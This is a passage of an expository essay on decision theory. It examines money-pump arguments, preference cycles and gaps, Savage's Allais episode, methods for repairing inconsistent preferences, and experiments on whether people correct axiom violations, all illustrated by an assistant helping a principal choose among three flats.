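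Their paper also shows that the inference would apply to people who avoid ambiguity, as many do. Suppose a patient can have a well-studied operation with a 50% chance of success, or either of two new ones. Exactly one of the new operations would work for this patient, but nobody knows how likely each is to be the one. A patient who prefers the well-studied operation to each of the others is avoiding ambiguity. Elga and Gustafsson prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, people who avoid ambiguity will in some situations pay to keep what they could have kept for free. If being open to exploitation were enough to make a preference a mistake, an assistant could object to this patient's caution. Some philosophers would accept that, but most patients would probably find the objection odd from an assistant that was supposed to be working from their own preferences.

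The philosopher David Lewis had a different view of what such arguments are for. He was writing about people whose beliefs lead them to accept bets that are certain to lose. In the passage Levy quotes, Lewis says that few people would exploit this, and that "you can refuse to do business" with one who tries. He is concerned instead that the victim holds two contradictory opinions about what the same transaction is worth. The principal does seem to hold two opinions about what A is worth compared with C, but their answers show this mismatch without any letting agent. If the mismatch is the real fault, the money pump illustrates it vividly but proves nothing further.

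### A single choice from all three

In 2013 Gustafsson proposed a version of the argument with no exploiter and no sequence of trades. The person chooses once from all three options. Whichever they choose, they prefer another, so they can't be satisfied. Foresight and planning don't help because there are no later trades to anticipate.

Levy objects that this assumes too much, because the preferences in a cycle are between pairs and don't settle what the person thinks when all three options are available. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome when those are the only choices. Given all three, he can happily choose Rome, which would be cultured and not cowardly. Levy thinks that, more generally, someone who prefers C to A when B isn't available may have no such preference when B is available, and so may choose A without regret.

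Levy allows that a person who copes in this way may still be irrational, but he objects that the argument doesn't show what is wrong with them. His objection also bears on the claim that none of the three flats is best. That claim follows if the principal's answers about pairs still hold when all three flats are available, and the assistant hasn't asked whether they do. It should put the three flats side by side and ask which the principal would take. The principal can't choose among all three by taking whichever flat is better on two of the three criteria, so they will have to think about the flats in some other way. They may have a clear favourite, which the assistant can then rent. Or they may say that whichever flat they imagine living in, they wish it were another, in which case Gustafsson's description fits them.

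### Gaps in preference

A person whose preferences have gaps can also lose money by trading, but their preferences don't force them to. Suppose the principal has a flat in the centre for £890 and can't choose between it and a flat by the sea. An agent offers a swap, and the principal accepts. The agent then offers the central flat back for £900. The principal can't choose between that and the seaside flat either, and accepts again. They now pay £10 more for the flat they had before.

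At both steps the principal could have refused without going against any preference. They can protect themselves completely by never taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down. They gave up the central flat at £890, so under this rule they can't take it at £900. They stay by the sea, which they like no less.

The rule never makes the principal act against a preference, as long as they know what choices are coming, look ahead, and have no cycles. Suppose they give up X for a later choice between Y and Z. The rule would make them act against a preference only if it ruled out Y, because they like Y less than X, and left them with Z, which they like even less than Y. By transitivity, they would then like both later options less than X, so if they had looked ahead, they would not have given X up.

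The last step fails if the person's preferences form a cycle. After moving from A to C to B, they can refuse to buy A back only by going against their preference for A over B.

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that rational preferences have no gaps, and he finds his money-pump argument for completeness compelling. The dispute depends largely on whether earlier offers count. The protective rule requires the principal to consider what they have already turned down, which is irrelevant under Decision-Tree Separability. If only the options ahead matter, the principal with the seaside flat may take the central one at £900, since they don't like it any less. Their preferences therefore permit them to lose £10 for nothing.

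An assistant has less reason to object to gaps in a principal's preferences than to cycles. A gap can lead to a loss, but the assistant can easily prevent it by keeping a short list of the offers the principal has turned down. It would be strange to insist that the principal rank the sea against the city just to avoid that loss. Insisting could even make matters worse, because forced answers can turn a gap into a cycle.

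### How much an exploiter could take

In practice, people rarely meet anyone who knows their preferences and controls all their options. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated how much money such a person could take from ordinary shoppers. They looked for households that bought one basket of food when they could have afforded another, and later bought the other when they could have afforded the first.

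Suppose that coffee costs £2 and cereal £1 in January, and a shopper buys four packs of coffee and two boxes of cereal for £10. In February the prices are the other way round, and the shopper buys two packs of coffee and four boxes of cereal, again for £10. In each month the other basket would have cost only £8. An exploiter who could buy each basket for £8 and sell it to the shopper for £10 would make £4 out of the £20 the shopper spent, so the money pump index is 20%. For two baskets x₁ and x₂, bought at prices p₁ and p₂, the index is:

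[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

Here p₁·x₁ is the cost of the first basket at the first set of prices, and so on. For longer loops, the top line has one term per basket, comparing its cost with that of the next basket in the loop at the same prices.

Echenique and colleagues studied two years of supermarket records, from 1991 to 1993, for 494 households in a Midwestern American city and found at least one inconsistency in 396 of them. The amount an exploiter could have taken was small, about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month. The inconsistencies tended to be more severe in older, poorer and less educated households, so the people with most to lose from an exploiter may be those least able to afford it.

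Even the 6% may overstate the problem. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not always what people paid, because some used coupons. They found that price errors of that size could account for all the inconsistencies, although their test tends to miss real inconsistencies. The number of inconsistent households is also a poor guide to how sensibly people shop. When the researchers simulated households that spent their money at random, only three or four of the 494 were inconsistent. They also describe the exploiter as fictional, since nobody was reselling groceries to these families.

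People may also learn from losing money. In a preference reversal, someone prefers a safe bet to a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. Suppose they value the long shot at £6 and the safe bet at £4. An exploiter can sell them the long shot for £6, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for £4, leaving them with no bet and £2 less. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, found that such reversals became less common when the experiment was simpler and more like a market. That suggests people in real markets are harder to exploit than their questionnaire answers imply. It doesn't tell us whether people who stopped reversing their preferences had discovered their real preferences or had only learned to avoid a loss.

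Competition also limits what exploiters can take. If the letting agent charges £55 to move the principal from A to C, a rival who can arrange the same move will offer it for £40, and the first agent will have to drop to £30. Fees will fall until they barely cover the cost of the paperwork. The principal might still keep cycling through the flats, but they would lose little money each time, though they would still have the trouble of moving. This protection fails if one agent manages all three flats or one landlord owns them all, because there is then no rival to undercut the fee.

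The letting agent also needs to know how much the principal would pay for each swap. The principal may have told only the assistant, so an assistant negotiating for them should not reveal those figures.

### Stopping the losses

When the agent makes the first offer, the assistant can warn the principal that this swap and the two after it would put them back in flat A, paying £110 more a month. The principal clearly prefers the same flat at a lower rent, so the warning doesn't rely on transitivity or any other axiom. If the principal agrees, the assistant can also refuse on their behalf any series of swaps that ends this way.

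The assistant has to stop the series in the right place. If it blocks only the last swap, the principal is left in B at £75 extra, which they like less than the A they started with. If it stops the series after the first swap, they have C at £55 extra, which they like better than A. So the assistant should stop the series after one swap, as a principal with foresight would.

Finishing in C doesn't make it the right flat, because where the principal finishes depends on where they started. Under the same policy, a principal who started in B would move to A and stop there, and one who started in C would stop in B. The policy protects the principal's money but leaves all three preferences unchanged, and it doesn't show which of them is mistaken, or that any of them is.

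A principal who hasn't rented anything yet has no flat that a letting agent could sell back to them. If they have seen all three flats side by side and can't choose one, the assistant can protect them from exploitation by any letting agent and still not know which flat to rent.

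## Which of the conflicting preferences should give way

The principal has said on two different days that they prefer flat A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they want a single ranking of the flats, at least one of these preferences has to change. The cycle doesn't show which one, because any two of the three preferences are consistent with each other.

If the principal removes the inconsistency by giving up one of the three preferences and keeping the other two, they must adopt the opposite of the one they gave up. Suppose they give up B over C but still prefer C to A and A to B. Transitivity then requires them to prefer C to B, so they can't call B and C equal or stay undecided between them.

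### What transitivity leaves open

Transitivity rules out the two possible cycles but gives no reason to choose among the six possible rankings of the flats.

This fits the general account of rationality in Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, explain that for Broome, rationality requires a person's mental states to be properly related to one another and has nothing to do with how those states arise or disappear. On this view, the principal is at fault for holding all three preferences together, not for holding any one of them, and changing any one would remove the inconsistency.

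Broome also doubts that people can come to meet a requirement just by reasoning from their belief in it. In his account, reasoning starts from attitudes a person already has and produces a new one, by a rule that seems right to them. It can't remove an attitude. Dietrich and colleagues worked this out formally in an earlier paper, *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*. Reasoning can lead someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well, but if they already prefer C to A, it can't make them stop.

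The principal choosing between the flats might think, "Rather A than B, and rather B than C, so rather A than C." That is good reasoning, but they still have their old preference for C over A. By the same rule, they can reason from B over C and C over A to B over A, and from C over A and A over B to C over B. A principal who kept reasoning like this would end up with six preferences, one in each direction for every pair of flats. Something other than reasoning has to remove three of them. Broome thinks automatic psychological processes normally do this, though he says little about what they are.

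In a passage that Dietrich and colleagues quote, the statistician Leonard Savage says that when he notices a cycle among three of his preferences, he feels uncomfortable, much as he does when two of his beliefs contradict each other. He then compares the three preferences and finds that at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". He doesn't explain why he gives up that preference rather than another.

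When the assistant shows the principal that their preferences form a loop, one of the preferences may fade, which leaves them with a ranking. But the assistant's description may have affected which one faded. If it says "you prefer A to B and B to C, and yet you prefer C to A," the preference for C over A sounds like the mistake, although the assistant could have started the loop with any of the three.

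### Looking for an error

Economists who advise on public policy have a version of this problem. Many of them attribute inconsistent choices to errors, such as inattention or a lack of self-control, and suppose that people have latent preferences that are consistent. On this view, an economist who could remove the effects of the errors would know which choice to correct.

Dietrich and colleagues object that finding an inconsistency doesn't justify correcting any particular choice. Their example is someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. To correct one of these choices, the economist needs evidence that something went wrong when the person formed that preference. It also has to be an error by the person's own standards, since the economist claims to be helping people by those standards.

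Sometimes there is evidence about which preference should give way. Suppose the principal misread the floor plan and thought flat A was bigger than flat B, when B is bigger. B is then better on both commute and size, so by their own rule they should prefer it to A. The cycle disappears and B comes first. But the assistant has only corrected a factual error, which it could have done without noticing the cycle.

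In the example as it stands, the principal has the facts right and formed all three preferences the same way, by counting the criteria on which each flat was better. Counting may well be a mistake, since it ignores how much better a flat is on each criterion, but if so, it's a mistake in all three answers. A principal who concludes that it is should reconsider all three, since they have no reason to reverse one and keep the other two.

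### Three rules for repairing the cycle

An assistant without evidence of an error could still follow a general rule about which preference to drop. Suppose that the principal hesitated longest over C and A, and that both times the assistant asked about A and B late at night. Three rules then look reasonable:

| Rule | Preference dropped | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the weakest preference | B over C | C, A, B |
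| Drop the one the principal hesitated over most | C over A | A, B, C |
| Drop the one formed in the worst conditions | A over B | B, C, A |

The principal would pay £25 a month to have B instead of C, £40 to have A instead of B, and £60 to have C instead of A. Reversing any one of these preferences while keeping the other two amounts takes a change of £125, which weakens the case for dropping the weakest preference on the grounds that the principal gives up the least. For example, if C is worth £60 more than A, and A is worth £40 more than B, then C must be worth £100 more than B. The principal would go from paying £25 to have B instead of C to paying £100 to have C instead of B.

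Hesitation is often a sign of doubt. In the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers more on pairs they found hard. But the principal hesitated most over the pair they priced highest. People can also take longer over a question because it matters more to them, and a quick answer may be careless.

The rule about bad conditions comes closest to what Dietrich and colleagues ask for, because it at least identifies something that could have gone wrong with one preference and not the others. But a tired person can choose well, so the rule only gives grounds for suspicion. The assistant can check by asking about A and B again in the morning. If the principal now prefers B, the cycle is gone and no rule is needed. If they still prefer A, the late hour is no longer a reason to drop that preference.

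So there is something to be said for each rule, and each leads to a different flat. An assistant that picks a rule has picked the flat too. So has a developer who builds one of the rules into the assistant, long before anyone goes looking for somewhere to live. (Whether an assistant may apply a repair at all, or only suggest one, is a separate matter.)

### Changing as few preferences as possible

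A more general idea is to keep as many of the person's preferences as possible. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, describes a method for this that again draws the preferences as points and arrows. It counts how many arrows one would have to add or remove to produce each possible ranking of the options, then picks the ranking that needs the fewest changes.

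The method doesn't help with the three flats. Three of the six possible rankings reverse one of the principal's preferences, and the other three reverse two. The method rules out the rankings that reverse two, which leaves the three the assistant was already trying to choose between.

Ties like this are common. In one of niplav's examples, which has seven options and a loop through five of them, 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings tie for best. When niplav tried the method on every possible pattern of arrows among three options, an average of about four rankings tied for the fewest changes. In a random sample of patterns with six options, the average was about 40. Real people's preferences are more orderly than random arrows, so they probably produce fewer ties.

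The method does better when most of the preferences agree with each other. Suppose someone prefers W to X and Y, X to Y and Z, and Y to Z, but also prefers Z to W. Every loop includes Z over W, and reversing that one preference gives the ranking W, X, Y, Z. No other single change works. If this person generally chooses by a fixed ranking, Z over W was probably a slip. But if they visited W and Z and only saw photographs of the others, Z over W is their best-informed preference, and the method discards it because it's outnumbered.

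The method is also slow if it checks every ranking. Ten options have about 3.6 million rankings, and 20 have more than two quintillion, so niplav calls it "absolutely infeasible" for larger problems. A quicker way is to find the best ranking of each small set of options and build up from there, which for 20 options means looking at about a million sets. The work still doubles with every option added, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large problem. This hardly matters to someone renting a flat, who would already have to answer 190 questions to compare 20 flats in pairs, and ties are a bigger worry than speed.

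It also isn't obvious what counts as a small change. The principal has said how much each preference is worth, and the amounts around the loop add up to £125 when they should add up to zero. Instead of reversing one preference, the assistant could subtract a third of the £125 from each, which keeps the largest single change as small as possible. C over A then falls from £60 to about £18. The other two fall below zero, so B becomes worth about £2 more than A, and C about £17 more than B. The resulting ranking of C, B, A reverses two of the principal's three preferences, so niplav's method would have ruled it out.

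Besides removing loops, the method adds missing preferences. Given three options and a single preference, for a over b, it returns three complete rankings, one for each position the third option could take. A principal who can't compare the seaside with the city would be assigned a preference between them. niplav asks whether adding a preference is a bigger change than removing one, and leaves the question open. For an assistant meant to work from the principal's own preferences, adding one looks at least as serious.

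### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed resolving conflicts between preferences by using what people want their own preferences to be. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, a reply to one of his posts, summarises the method. Armstrong would collect a person's separate preferences, each with the picture of the world the person had in mind at the time. He would then sort them by level, so that wanting a cigarette comes below wanting not to want one. He would combine them from the top level down, letting the result at each level affect how he combines the next. The result would be a single utility function, which gives every outcome a score.

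Suppose the principal says, "I've moved for more space before, and hated the journey to work. When the criteria conflict, I want to go by the commute." That gives the ranking B, C, A, so the preference for A over B should give way. This repair is more plausibly on the principal's own terms than one made by any of the three rules, because the principal gave the reason for preferring it.

Preferences about preferences can also conflict. The same principal may be tired of letting work decide where they live. They may believe in trusting their strongest feelings, which favours keeping C over A, and in distrusting anything they decided late at night, which counts against A over B. Keeping C over A leaves two possible repairs, and dropping A over B is one of them, so the principal can follow both beliefs. If their strongest feelings had come late at night, the two beliefs would conflict. The assistant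 could then ask which belief the principal would rather act on, but people have fewer settled views at each higher level, and eventually they will have none.

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong writes that human preferences are contradictory, and that people may answer the same question differently depending on when and how it is asked. He expects even more contradictions when the questions are unfamiliar. Few people have considered which of their preferences about flats they would prefer to have, so their answers are likely to be among the less stable. A reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, and Armstrong replied that it was a bit of both. An assistant that asks such questions to settle a conflict may therefore help create the preference it relies on.

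A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *A theory of human values*, wasn't sure that anyone should force a person's preferences into a utility function if the person has no higher-level preference for having one. The commenter also thought that one eventually has to rely on a method chosen in advance. If so, Armstrong's proposal reduces the assistant's influence over the outcome but doesn't remove it, because someone other than the principal still decides how the levels of preference combine.

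### Savage and the four gambles

Savage once had to settle a conflict between two of his own preferences, and left a record of how he did it. In May 1952 he was at a conference in Paris to present his theory of rational choice. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954, gives the gambles in dollars:

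| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Savage chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, as many people do. He explains that these people don't think a chance of a larger prize is worth a small risk of getting nothing when $500,000 is guaranteed. When the chances of winning are 10% and 11%, they see them as nearly the same, so the gamble with the much larger prize looks better.

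These two choices don't fit Savage's own theory, in which a gamble is worth the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Write u for the value he puts on a prize. Choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means that:

u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

Taking 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides leaves:

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

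Choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 means that:

0.1 × u($2,500,000) + 0.9 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($500,000) + 0.89 × u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($0) from both sides gives the reverse of the earlier result, so no values for the prizes can fit both choices. Savage had violated the independence axiom, which says that adding the same extra prospect to two gambles should not change which one a person prefers. Gambles 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of $500,000, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing turns them into Gambles 3 and 4.

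Savage then found another way to look at the gambles. He imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. So he looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4. Both choices now came down to whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the gift, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and reversed the other, now preferring Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. It seemed to him that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

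### Why the table settled it for Savage

Dietrich and colleagues looked for the error that Savage thought he had corrected. When he answered Allais at lunch, he knew every prize and its probability, and he wasn't giving in to a temptation against his better judgement. He reached his new preference by reasoning, but the reasoning started from his preference for the gift, which was as much a gut reaction as his answers to Allais. Savage himself says he was consulting his "purely personal taste".

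Their explanation is that Savage approved of the ticket table. He had built his theory on tables of this kind, with a row for each act and a column for each way the world might turn out, so he had good reason to trust a preference he formed while looking at one. When he found he had opposite preferences about Gambles 3 and 4, he sided with the one that came from the table.

Someone else could accept independence, go through the same steps, and reverse the other preference. Ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000 are worth about $2.27 million on average. A person who looks at tickets 1 to 11 and prefers those chances to the gift should keep their original preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 and reverse their preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2. The table shows that the two choices should match, but which way they match depends on the person's taste.

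Savage's illustration has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car, and he realises that he has made an error. But he could just as well conclude that he is usually too fussy about sums like $93.85, and buy the radio. Dietrich and colleagues point out that economists often appeal to this kind of oversensitivity to explain why people are so cautious about small gambles.

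A person can also reject the axiom. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain $500,000. If they draw it after taking Gamble 4, they have given up only an 11% chance of $500,000, and were likely to win nothing whichever gamble they chose. A person who would mind the first outcome much more has a reason to keep choosing as Savage did at lunch, much as Maurice had a reason to treat staying at home as two different options. Savage wrote that people who keep both preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle behind the axiom.

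Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further. He describes an analysis like Savage's as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be convincing in one case and not in another, where a different argument may be better. On this view, a person who isn't moved by the table hasn't necessarily failed to understand it. (Later experiments tested how many people the argument persuades.)

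An assistant could try to do for the flats what the ticket table did for the gambles, by asking how much rent the principal would pay to save a minute's travel and how much for an extra square metre, then adding up the totals for each flat. As long as those rates stay fixed, this will always produce a ranking. A principal who thinks this is the right way to compare homes is in Savage's position, and can give up whichever answers disagree with the totals. Another principal might find it absurd to price a living room by the metre, and would then have no reason to trust the totals over their own answers. Even if the totals briefly persuaded them, Dietrich and colleagues' analysis suggests that the old preference may return the next time they see two flats side by side.

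### Whether to repair the cycle at all

All of these methods assume that the principal would be better off with consistent preferences. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, has asked whether someone with inconsistent preferences has any reason, by their own standards, to become more consistent.

The usual answer is that they can lose money for nothing, as the principal did by accepting the letting agent's three swaps. But the principal also preferred the result of each swap to what they had before it, so by those preferences their situation improved three times. Grace asks why they should change their preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

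The problem gets worse when one works out what the preferences imply together. Suppose someone is always indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They would swap $1 for an apple and the apple for $2, or the reverse, and be equally happy throughout. By repeating these swaps they can get from any sum of money to any other, so in a sense they value all sums, and everything money can buy, equally. They could then equally well call it an improvement to become more consistent or less consistent.

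Grace notes that people who are slightly inconsistent don't seem to value everything equally, and that they seem to get more consistent over time. This suggests that people hold some preferences much more firmly than others, and judge the rest by them. Hardly any tenant would decide, on reflection, that paying £110 more for the same flat was fine because each step had felt like progress. That gives the principal a good reason to stop the swaps, but they can do that without changing their cyclic preferences. To have a reason to change those preferences, they must also want something else, such as choices that fit together. Many people do want that, according to Bar-Hillel and Margalit. It gives them a reason to accept one of the repairs, but doesn't help them choose which.

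The principal can also keep all the preferences in the cycle, because choosing a flat doesn't require ranking all three. They can take C from the three and still say that they would choose B if only B and C were on offer. If they have no favourite among the three, they can draw lots, which at least stops the result from depending on the order in which the assistant showed them the flats.

This works for a single decision that the principal makes in person. It works less well if they want the assistant to watch the market for six months and sign for a good flat while they are abroad. The assistant would have to weigh cost against commute and size repeatedly, for flats the principal has never seen, and it can't work out how to do that from the three answers.

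## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

One way to find out whether a cycle is a fault by the principal's own standards is to show it to them and see whether they want to change anything. Gilboa's *Questions in Decision Theory* uses this test to define rationality, counting behaviour as rational for a person if and only if they don't wish to change it once someone has analysed it for them. The analysis can set out a principle such as transitivity and show how their choices break it, but it can't add new facts about the options.

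By this test, Savage's choices over lunch were irrational for him, because he reversed one after studying his table. The same choices are rational for anyone who studies the table and keeps both. The test suits an assistant that wants to object only on the principal's own terms, since the principal gives the verdict. But the verdict also depends on how the assistant presents the analysis. A principal who doesn't follow the explanation will probably keep their choices and so count as rational. One who wants to look sensible may change them and count as irrational. Researchers who have tried the test on people disagree about the results, partly for reasons like these.

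### Arguments for and against independence

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people two choices like the ones Allais had put to Savage. They then showed each person an argument for answering the other way and asked again. Few people changed their choices, and violations of independence remained common. Only 29 people took part and no money was at stake, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*.

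*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse have since found the same thing with larger samples and real money. In Humphrey and Kruse's 2024 experiment, 147 people made two choices like Savage's, with the prizes set out by ticket number as in his table. The 60 who violated independence then read an argument like Savage's, and the 87 who respected it read an argument for choosing as Savage had at lunch. Everyone then chose again.

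| First choices | Argument they read | Respected independence afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected independence (87) | Against | 54 | 33 |
| Violated independence (60) | For | 32 | 28 |

The arguments barely changed the total number of violations, which went from 60 to 61. More than half of the violators (32) switched to following independence, but more than a third of the others (33) switched to violating it. An assistant usually objects only to people who are being inconsistent, so it would have seen violations fall from 60 to 28 and might have concluded that 32 people had corrected a mistake. The 33 people who switched the other way are a reason to doubt that, because their choices had been consistent until they read a single argument.

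The argument for independence persuaded 53% of its readers and the argument against it 36%, so people weren't simply obeying whatever they read. They also seemed to care whether they had a reason for their choices. Half of the 32 who came round had started with the reverse of Savage's pattern, taking the riskier gamble where he took the safer one and vice versa. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for choosing that way. After the second round, 50 of the 61 remaining violations followed Savage's original pattern, which does have an argument for it.

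### Accepting a rule and breaking it

In these experiments, researchers explained independence using gambles the person had already chosen between. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead began by asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a pattern of coloured circles. Each circle could stand for any gamble with prizes of up to $30. The transitivity pattern meant that someone who chose A over B and B over C would get A rather than C. Participants could have the choice between A and C made by the rule or make it themselves, and their decision could affect their pay.

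Six of the rules were axioms. Two were transitivity and independence. A third, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that someone who picks an option from a set should still pick it when another option is removed. The other three were dominance (take the gamble with the better chance of reaching any given prize), consistency (make the same choice when the same pair comes up again) and branch independence, which is closely related to independence. On average, about 85% of people accepted each axiom. The figure for transitivity and independence was 83%.

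People might accept rules just to please the experimenter or to avoid choosing. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added "control axioms", each the reverse of a real one. Under reversed transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. People accepted the reversed rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Participants next made 33 choices between gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to cause violations. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once, as did 75% of those who had accepted independence with that rule. Across all six rules, people broke the ones they had accepted in 30% of the tests and the ones they had declined in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. An assistant therefore can't tell from a principal's choices whether they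 accept transitivity.

When someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule and the choices on one screen. The person could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
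| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom, they usually changed their choices, as Savage had. When the conflict was with a reversed rule, they more often gave up the rule. For the independence axiom, though, the most common response was to change neither, which is closer to what Slovic and Tversky found.

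Over a third of all conflicts with the axioms remained at the end of the experiment. Some people may have been tired. In a version that produced more conflicts, people left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. Nielsen and Rehbeck also allow that a person may reasonably want to keep both a general rule and a particular choice that violates it. An assistant told to "leave it" can't tell which reason applies unless it asks.

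### Which violations people correct

The overall figure of 47% is weighted towards the axioms with the most conflicts, and dominance alone accounts for 194 of the 468. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, without letting people with many violations count more than others. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit each axiom with how often they changed them to fit its reverse. The difference was reliable for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They conclude there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four as mistakes.

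That conclusion is most convincing for independence, where it agrees with the earlier experiments. It is weaker for consistency. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with that axiom, but there were only seven conflicts with its reverse, too few for a useful comparison.

Bayle and colleagues point out that their result for transitivity also has a weakness. In two of the three tests, one gamble was clearly better than the others, so anyone who chose in a cycle had probably not been paying attention and would readily agree that they had made a mistake. The result is weaker evidence about a principal who has a good reason for each preference in the cycle.

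Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. This time 78% of people accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its reverse, which suggests that many hadn't understood the rules or weren't trying to. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. That difference is again reliable, but 21% is far below the roughly 71% found for the axiom in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Most people online who accepted the axiom and broke it left their choices unchanged.

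Anyone whose preferences among the three flats form a cycle violates the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, a principal violates it if they choose C from all three flats but would choose B if only B and C were on offer.

The laboratory violations had a different cause, though. In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's examples, a person chooses a 40% chance of $6 over a 20% chance of $10, but switches to the $10 gamble when a 20% chance of $7 is added. The added gamble is worse than the $10 gamble, and probably makes the $10 gamble look better by comparison. Someone who sees this has an obvious reason to think they were misled. The principal's preferences about the flats come from a rule they can explain, so they may be less willing to call those preferences a mistake.

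### People who never accepted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues object that this leaves out anyone who doesn't accept transitivity, chooses in a cycle and stands by it, even though that person is the clearest example of someone who doesn't think a cycle is a mistake.

In their own experiment, Herweg and colleagues took 237 people in Bonn, mostly students, through the same three stages with four axioms. This time everyone reviewed all the relevant choices, including the consistent ones. The researchers called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and told people only what each assistant would have chosen, without saying that their own choices were inconsistent. They also left out the reversed rules, which they suspected had made the real ones look better. Acceptance averaged 61% across the four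 axioms and was 68% for transitivity.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73% (30 of 41 people).

"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these people. Only 29% of the intentional cases involved someone who had changed their mind about the axiom. The rest had declined it at the start and stuck with that, but someone can decline to let a rule choose for them and still agree with the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people generally dislike having choices made for them, and that someone who agrees with a rule may expect to follow it without help.

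When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to a little under half. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments is therefore about whom to count. The narrower group matters for an assistant, because an appeal to transitivity relies on the principal's own standards only if the principal accepts transitivity. Even in that group, the Bonn results suggest that people who clearly resolve the inconsistency are about equally likely to change their choices or drop the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results are much more favourable to the rule, but they include the two tests in which one gamble was obviously better.

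### Regret and the display

Herweg and colleagues also picked gambles that people might have a reason to choose inconsistently. In one pair, a single random draw decided what both gambles would pay:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30. The first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. But someone who takes the first may get nothing when the second would have paid €30. If they take the second, the most they can miss out on is €21. A person who hates that kind of regret could sensibly take the second.

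Regret can also make preferences cyclic, because what a person would miss out on depends on which option they turned down. Maurice defended his preferences in much the same way.

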